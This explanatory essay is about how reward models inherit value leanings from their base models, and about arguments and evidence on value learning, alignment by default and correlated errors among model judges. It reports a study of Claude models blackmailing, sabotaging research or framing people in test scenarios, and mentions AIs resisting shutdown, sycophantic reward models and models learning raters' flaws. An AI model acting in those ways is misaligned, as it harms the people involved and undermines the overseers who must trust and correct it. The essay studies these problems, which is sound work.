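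If the reward models had differed from the users' ranking in unrelated ways, their tau with each other would have been only about 0.12. They therefore share a standard that these users don't. The test may explain some of this difference, since the users saw pictures and answered a different question ("Which do you rank higher?"). The users were also volunteers, not a representative sample.

The models gave high ranks to emotional ideas. Five of the ten put "Unconditional love" first, though one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The users' favourite, "Universe", had an average rank of 320 among the models. More worryingly, the users ranked "Black people" around 200th and the models around 6,600th. Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups often appear in the unsafe answers that raters reject, so reward models learn to give the names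 themselves lower scores.

### Agency and communion

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" came from just two models and one question. To test whether it was part of a wider pattern, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary that psychologists had compiled to measure two broad kinds of concern, agency and communion. Agency is concern with achieving one's own goals, as in "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion is concern with forming and keeping relationships, as in "love", "family" and "friendship".

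The researchers scored these words with the same ten reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They used 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed for questions about the worst thing. Familiarity alone wouldn't explain this, because a model that simply gave higher rewards to familiar words would favour the same words in both cases.

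The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the two families' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the ranks were normally distributed, a random result from the family that favoured a kind of word would rank it higher than a random result from the other family about 61% of the time, so the two families overlap a good deal. The evidence is also limited because most of the 54 questions were rewordings of each other and two of the four Gemma-based models were versions of the same model.

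Llama-based models favoured agency only by comparison with Gemma-based ones. The table shows the average number of agency and communion words among each family's ten highest-scoring tokens.

| Base model | Communion words in top ten | Agency words in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 5 | 0 |
| Llama | 3.67 | 2.33 |

Both families had more communion words than agency words at the top, so they share a preference for communion and differ in its strength.

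A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed when the questions were negative. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed the same, so they may reflect how readily each family rewards those words whatever the question.

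### Tracing the difference to word probabilities

Christian and colleagues next tested the language models themselves, measuring the probability that small versions of Llama and Gemma gave to each agency and communion noun as an answer to the same questions. The same split appeared in versions from both before and after Meta and Google tuned the models to follow instructions, so the difference began in pretraining, when the models learned to predict text. The study doesn't show whether the training text or something else about pretraining caused it.

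To find the words on which two language models differ most, the researchers gave each word the score

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the word's probability in Gemma and q its probability in Llama. The first part keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the list. A word with a probability of 0.1 in Gemma and 0.5 in Llama scores 0.3 × log 5, or 0.48. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score of some 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol.

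"Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with model size. Larger models may just be more certain of their first answer, although the growing gap looks like the opposite of utility convergence. If a larger Gemma were more certain of "Love", and its probability for the word in the example fell from 0.1 to 0.01 as a result, the score would double to 1.00 even though neither model's top answer had changed.

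### Identical training and more feedback

The ten public reward models differed in other ways besides their base models, so the researchers also trained their own. They started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both with the same settings on the same 77,000 pairs of answers. The gap between the two in agency and communion narrowed early in training but stopped changing about a third of the way through, before it had closed.

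Training brought the two models' rankings closer together. The Gemma-based model ranked "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower than before, while the Llama-based model ranked "families" higher and "decision" lower. The feedback therefore contained some information about these values, but not enough to eliminate the difference between the models.

More feedback narrowed the difference between Llama and Gemma. Using a second dataset, the researchers varied the number of preference pairs from 13,000 to 106,000 and estimated that overcoming the difference takes roughly 100,000 or more. But a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma, and its gap with the other two remained even at 106,000 pairs. Three model families are too few to show how much base models differ in general.

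A large gap also remained between two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their developers used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write, which may also preserve its leanings. The "love" and "freedom" models in the 2025 study came from the same developers and model line, so the contrast between them may be larger than ordinary training would produce.

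Each point in these comparisons is a single trained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results show that chance affects reward models too. The direction of the gap is more trustworthy than its exact size, because the direction was the same with both datasets and in the public models.

### What the feedback leaves open

A simplified reward model shows how a base model's leanings can survive training. Suppose the reward is w₁a + w₂b, where a is how clear an answer is and b is how far it puts communion above agency. For a pair of answers, the difference in reward is

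w₁(a⁺ − a⁻) + w₂(b⁺ − b⁻)

If the two answers in every pair have the same b, the second term is always zero. The loss then doesn't depend on w₂, and a model that favours love fits the feedback exactly as well as one that favours freedom. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes more generally that comparisons don't determine the reward for answers unlike those in the data.

Real feedback often comes close to this. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined two widely used sets of preference pairs and found that the chosen and rejected answers expressed nearly the same positions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Most pairs differed in length, tone or style. Christian and colleagues used other datasets, but those probably also contain few comparisons that require a choice between love and freedom.

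It is less clear how the base model determines the preferences that the feedback does not. One possibility is that the feedback teaches a reward model to favour answers that fit the question, and that "freedom" fits better in Llama's representations while "love" fits better in Gemma's. This would explain why rewards follow word probabilities. It would also be consistent with the 2025 study's finding that most of the reward models gave higher rewards to more common words.

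The experiments support a narrow conclusion, that where feedback gives no guidance, a reward model's preferences depend on which base model it was built from. One-word answers probably make the effect look larger than it is in ordinary use, because raters mostly compare full replies, so their feedback gives the least guidance on single words. In the 2025 study, a search for longer high-scoring answers found similar themes, but many of the results were ungrammatical strings that no assistant would write.

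Reward models can also agree for bad reasons. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions they had answered correctly when the user offered no opinion. All five tended to favour a wrong answer if the user had suggested it, perhaps because people like to hear that they are right. A good benchmark score also doesn't show what a reward model has inherited from its base model. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that a model's rank on a standard benchmark did not predict its bias about gender or occupations.

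### From reward model to assistant

A reward model affects users only through the assistants that developers train with it. In the usual method, the assistant learns to earn high rewards but pays a penalty for moving away from the language model it started as. The ideal result is

P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x) × e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

where β sets how much the reward counts and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the old model is twice as likely to answer "freedom" as "love", and the reward for "freedom" is higher by 1. With β = 1, the new model is 2 × e, or about 5.4, times as likely to answer "freedom". A developer who builds both the assistant and the reward model on Llama may therefore add Llama's leaning twice.

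Christian and colleagues did not train assistants with their reward models, so they have not shown that agency and communion carry over to assistants. Eisenstein and colleagues did train language models with theirs, and found that the trained models' answers closely fitted the particular reward model used. Other reward models trained on the same human choices disagreed more about these answers than about answers from before the training.

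*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an independent replication. The researchers trained Qwen and Llama models on the same two feedback datasets, using two training methods. The models then chose what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to balance the two well.

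With either dataset and either method, Qwen gave more weight to being informative and Llama more to appearances. The feedback shifted both models, mostly in the first quarter of training, but their profiles still differed. Under one of the methods, the models did converge in the balance of honesty and kindness they tried to project. All the models trained with a reward model used the same one, so this study concerns the assistant's starting point rather than the reward model's.

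Other evidence suggests that the base model matters less. Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers. Bhatia and colleagues found that this stage had the most influence on the positions a model expressed. Training Llama on one collection of examples made it much more neutral about immigration, while another collection made it more supportive. Later training on ordinary preference pairs changed the models' positions little.

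Bhatia and colleagues then wrote pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the chosen answers supported immigration, training Llama directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, made it far more supportive of immigration. Training with a reward model had almost no effect, which the researchers attribute to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a strong enough penalty, even a clear difference between two reward models might hardly show in the assistants trained with them.

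*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* followed the open model Olmo 3 throughout its training and likewise found that its values changed most while it was learning from example answers and preference pairs. By contrast, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that models' cognitive biases came mainly from pretraining.

Differences between assistants also depend on how researchers ask about preferences. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations, in five question formats. Among the five models that gave enough usable answers, about 88% of the variation between models' preferences depended on the format. A difference that appears with one format, such as a request for a one-word answer, may therefore not appear with another.

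## What agreement between models offers value learning

People can show a machine only a small sample of what they value, through their ratings, choices and instructions. A hopeful argument says that this is enough, because capable models will already have the right concepts:

1. Capable learners settle on much the same concepts.
2. What people value is among those concepts.
3. A little feedback is therefore enough to point a model at what people value.

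Agreement between models is evidence for the first premise, but the other two need support of their own.

### Natural abstractions and alignment by default

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls the first premise the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into three claims. Abstractability means that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information about the system that matters far away from it. For example, a gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but its angle is all we need to know about it to predict what the gearbox will do. Human-compatibility means that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, such as "tree" and "car". Convergence means that many kinds of learner end up using roughly the same summaries.

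Capable models agree fairly well about which inputs are similar, which gives some support to convergence. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of safety research, lists Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation paper among the relevant work. Human-compatibility is harder to test with today's models because they learn from text and pictures that people made. They would pick up human concepts even if no other kind of mind would. A defender can answer that value learning only requires a model to have the concepts, however it got them.

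The theory is unfinished. *Natural Abstractions*, an outside review, gives formal proofs of several of the theory's results but criticises its progress, methods and relevance to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want.

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argues for the second premise by comparing human values to trees. Networks learn simple representations of trees even though trees are messy products of evolution, so human values could be a natural concept despite being messy in the same way. Wentworth gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained only to predict will learn a simple representation of human values.

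This may be harder for values than for trees, because learners can share the concepts people care about but weigh them differently, as the Llama and Gemma reward models did with love and freedom. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx is more optimistic in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. People care about far more than their behaviour can show, but de Font-Reaulx argues that human values have a structure that lets a machine infer the rest from a limited sample.

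The last step in Wentworth's argument is to train a second model on human feedback and give it access to the first. The feedback will be flawed, but the first model's representation of human values offers an easy way to predict most of it. With luck, the second model will rely on that representation and never learn the flaws. Wentworth gives this step a 10–20% chance if the representation exists. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it exists gives 7–14% for the whole argument, which Wentworth rounds to about 10%.

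### Knowing what people value without acting on it

A model can represent what people value without being motivated by it, just as a network that predicts beauty ratings need not prefer beautiful pictures. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes the general point with its orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, so a system could be very good at all three and still have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal.

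One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is right and then want to do it. Bostrom answers with David Hume's view that a belief can't motivate anyone without a desire. The thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong, because a system might have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming them.

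The best reply to the orthogonality thesis is that it concerns what is possible, not what is likely. Bostrom says this himself, and adds that the thesis doesn't show how easy it would be to give a system any particular goal. Developers train models on human writing and then reward the answers people prefer, so they aren't picking goals at random. Base models also seem to pass on leanings as well as knowledge to the models built from them. A model's understanding of human values therefore doesn't show that it will act well, but training may still make it do so.

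Bostrom also argued that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and keeping their final goals unchanged. Two models that both resisted being shut down might therefore still have different final goals.

### Feedback that fits more than one goal

Training might also point a model at something close to, but different from, human values. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world has a genocide in a country the pictures hardly show, so the person ranks it as highly as a peaceful world. But if one of the pictures is of a news broadcast showing mass graves, the person ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that people want killings kept out of the news.

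The person ranks worlds by estimating how good each one is, but people care about how good the world really is, including for strangers they will never meet. Their estimates also rely on concepts that may not refer to anything. Someone might care whether ghosts are happy, and it is unclear what an AI should do about that if there are no ghosts. Wentworth thinks the main conceptual barrier to alignment is the problem of matching people's concepts to things in the world.

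More feedback of the same kind can make the problem worse. Suppose a model could learn either "choose what is good for people" or "choose what raters approve of", and that these rules give different answers in 5% of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that the rules never differ and both fit the data perfectly. With 100 comparisons, the chance falls to 0.6%. Where the rules differ, the one about raters fits better, because raters produced the data.

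Alignment by default therefore needs feedback that is good enough for a model to identify human values but too poor for it to learn how raters go wrong. Wentworth admits that such feedback may not exist. Real reward models learn some of their raters' weaknesses, such as favouring a wrong answer because the user suggested it.

Developers can't solve this just by removing bad raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they would vary at random. Most people were more consistent than chance, but consistency ranged gradually from low to high, with no separate group of bad raters.

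The natural abstraction hypothesis offers the best reply to the pointers problem. Wentworth notes that even an alien with a very different picture of the world could recognise trees, because knowing about one tree helps to predict others. If people's welfare is a pattern of this kind, a model could learn to track welfare itself and not just signs of it. But a model can also learn the pattern of raters' approval, so the feedback would still have to favour welfare over approval.

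### The cost of a near miss

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *Value is Fragile* that a system with almost all human values could still produce a worthless future. If it lacked only people's dislike of boredom, it might find one excellent experience and repeat it forever. If it valued the feeling of discovery or friendship but not actual discovery or friendship, it might produce the feelings without any discoveries or friends.

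Whether a near miss loses this much value depends on how values combine. Suppose the worth of a life is its pleasure multiplied by its novelty, and a system has 10 units of effort to divide between them. The best division is 5 and 5, which gives 25.

| What the system maximises | Pleasure | Novelty | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure × novelty | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Pleasure⁰·⁶ × novelty⁰·⁴ | 6 | 4 | 24 |
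| Pleasure alone | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Giving pleasure somewhat too much weight reduces the worth of a life by 4%, while leaving out novelty reduces it to zero. But if the worth of a life were pleasure plus novelty, leaving out novelty wouldn't reduce it at all, because extra pleasure would make up for it.

*On the fragility of values* replies to Yudkowsky that values are fragile while someone is defining them but fairly robust once the definition is complete. Let U be a complete measure of human values, and let W be an alien preference whose value ranges from 0 to 1. A system that maximises U + W loses at most one unit of U, because W can't make up for a larger loss. If one unit is a small part of U, the result is still good. A comment on the same page adds that the world can contain plenty of something that nobody is trying to maximise, such as carbon dioxide.

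Yudkowsky's examples also involve systems that push a goal to its extreme. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far an assistant can push its goal, but nobody knows whether this would be enough for a much more capable system.

Agreement between models is a poor way to check whether they are missing a value, because models that learned from the same sources could all lack the same one.

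### How far trained-in values generalise

Researchers have begun to test how well a model applies values from its training to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude models in fictional scenarios where the models could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers then compared several kinds of extra training for Claude Sonnet 4.

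| Extra training | Size (tokens) | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of a model behaving well in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also gives its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data supports the hopeful argument best. In that data, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, but after training on it, the model behaved better when it had to act for itself. That would be expected if the model already had a concept of ethical conduct and the training pointed to it. The model also did better on a broader audit than models trained on scenarios resembling the test.

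Ordinary feedback can be weak. The examples without reasons lowered the rate by only 7 percentage points, even though they all showed the right choice in a similar scenario. Choosing examples by their scores from Anthropic's preference model, a reward model, worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think those scores were a poor guide for such scenarios.

Training base models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% with the best mixture. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

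But the advice data required far more guidance than a few ratings. Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution, and without that step the rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The new values were also partly tied to a character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI another name, and models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think.

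Kutasov and colleagues mostly tested two sizes of one company's models, and they can't rule out misbehaviour in situations they didn't test. Nearly everyone condemns blackmail, so their results are also weak evidence about values on which people disagree. Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary preference pairs hardly changed a model's political positions, which suggests that contested values may need more explicit training.

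### Whose values to learn

When people disagree, developers have to decide what a model should learn. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) points out that the usual method, fitting one reward model to everyone's choices, treats disagreement as noise around a single true preference. Some disagreement is noise, but some comes from real differences in values.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) separates the two as the beholder index does, by asking people the same question twice. Let D_diff be the chance that two different people choose differently, and D_same the chance that one person chooses differently the second time. Then

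D_diff − D_same = τ/2

where τ measures lasting disagreement between people. If half of them always choose answer A and half always choose B, D_diff is 0.5, D_same is 0 and τ is 1. If everyone chooses at random each time, both chances are 0.5 and τ is 0. The method assumes that people judge afresh the second time, so anyone who remembers and repeats their first answer will make lasting disagreement look larger.

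Developers could train only on the shared part of people's preferences, using comparisons where most people agree and τ is low. This suits rules against blackmail, but it gives a model little guidance on abstract art, where most taste is private. Pooling everyone's votes covers more questions but disadvantages minorities. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups, and warns that collecting diverse views doesn't help if the method then selects only one.

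*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes two ways a model can preserve disagreement. A distributional model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would. An Overton model, named after the Overton window, the range of views a society considers acceptable, presents all reasonable answers.

A reward model for the distributional approach needs to predict a spread of scores. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) introduces one that does, and finds that people's ratings often fall into clusters or opposing camps instead of varying slightly around an average. Such a model could distinguish a divisive picture from a mediocre one with the same average rating. Training and checking it requires many ratings, and someone has to choose which population they come from.

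Matching the spread of preferences in a population can also serve individuals worse than always choosing the majority's favorite. If 55% of readers prefer the metaphor of time as a river and 45% prefer time as a thief, a model that always writes "river" satisfies 55% of them. A model that uses each metaphor as often as readers prefer it satisfies only 50.5% on average (0.55² + 0.45²).

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to summarise their answers. The Overton approach of presenting every reasonable view works for a question about abortion, but it doesn't help a company that needs one logo. Someone must also still decide which views are reasonable.

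**Each person's taste.** *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes personalised reward models, which adapt to a user from a small amount of information. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reviews some models that work somewhat like Higashi's, in that they predict a rating from how the numbers that describe an item interact with those that describe a rater.

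The main drawback of personal models is that they need data from every user. Higashi's results for art used 100 ratings from each person, and a viewer's age or education is a poor substitute for those ratings. A personal model may also learn which flattery works on its user. Some decisions affect people who disagree with each other, so a driverless car, for example, can't follow each pedestrian's moral views.

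The best target for value learning depends on the kind of judgment. The evidence on people favours personal models for art, where tastes differ widely and one person's choice rarely harms another. For serious harms, developers have better reason to use the judgments people share.

### Whether agreement shows that a judgment is right

If many models prefer the same answer, that seems like good evidence for it. How good depends on whether the models make the same errors. Suppose m judges' errors each have a variance of σ², and any two judges' errors correlate at r. The variance of their average error is

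σ²(1 + (m − 1)r) / m

For n independent judges, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

n = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For 28 judges whose errors correlate at 0.6, the effective number of independent judges is 28/17.2, or about 1.6. It stays below 1/0.6, or about 1.67, however many such judges there are. The rankings by the 28 models that judged music videos correlated at 0.57, but some of that agreement may reflect real differences in quality rather than shared errors.

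Two recent studies measured the correlation between models' errors directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers.

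| Judges | Task | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's 9 models | Relation between sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli's 9 models | Better answer | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| 5 small open models, each with two prompts | Better answer | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Better answer (safety data) | 0.60 | 1.4 |

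On the sentence task, Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent. Asking them to reason first made their errors more alike.

Kohli estimated that ten people would count as four to six independent judges. This may be too high, because Kohli drew each answer at random from the pooled human answers, which left out any lasting similarities between particular people.

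Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the two models with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that model judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy.

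Shared judgments can have serious consequences even when the models come from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms used randomly chosen models to rank applicants, and each firm interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the rankings had been independent. Every firm was hiring for the same job, so some of those applicants may have been unsuited to it.

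Mistakes in the answer key could explain much of the correlation among the best models. Suppose 5% of the key is wrong, and three judges are each right 97% of the time, with independent errors. When the key is wrong, all three will usually disagree with it, so they will appear about 92% accurate and their apparent errors will correlate at 0.59. Hossain and colleagues' three leading models were 92% accurate on the general data, with a correlation of 0.56. Adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among the ten weaker judges, but a few wrong labels matter more for judges that make few errors of their own. Nobody has shown that 5% of this key is wrong, so the models may well share real mistakes. On the safety data, they matched the key only 71% of the time, which a few wrong labels can't explain.

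A more independent panel isn't always more accurate. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 on the general data. But the majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

It may be unclear which answers to questions about values should count as correct. The philosophers Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that alignment researchers must take seriously the possibility that natural selection shaped some human values in ways that undermine them. If people share a value only because it helped their ancestors reproduce, their agreement is weak evidence that the value is right. Agreement between models that learned from the same web pages is weak evidence for a similar reason.

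If developers only want to know what people like, they can check the models against new human ratings. A 29th model like the 28 in the example would raise the effective number of judges by about 0.001. An equally reliable judge with independent errors would raise it by about 1, if the average gave that judge enough weight.
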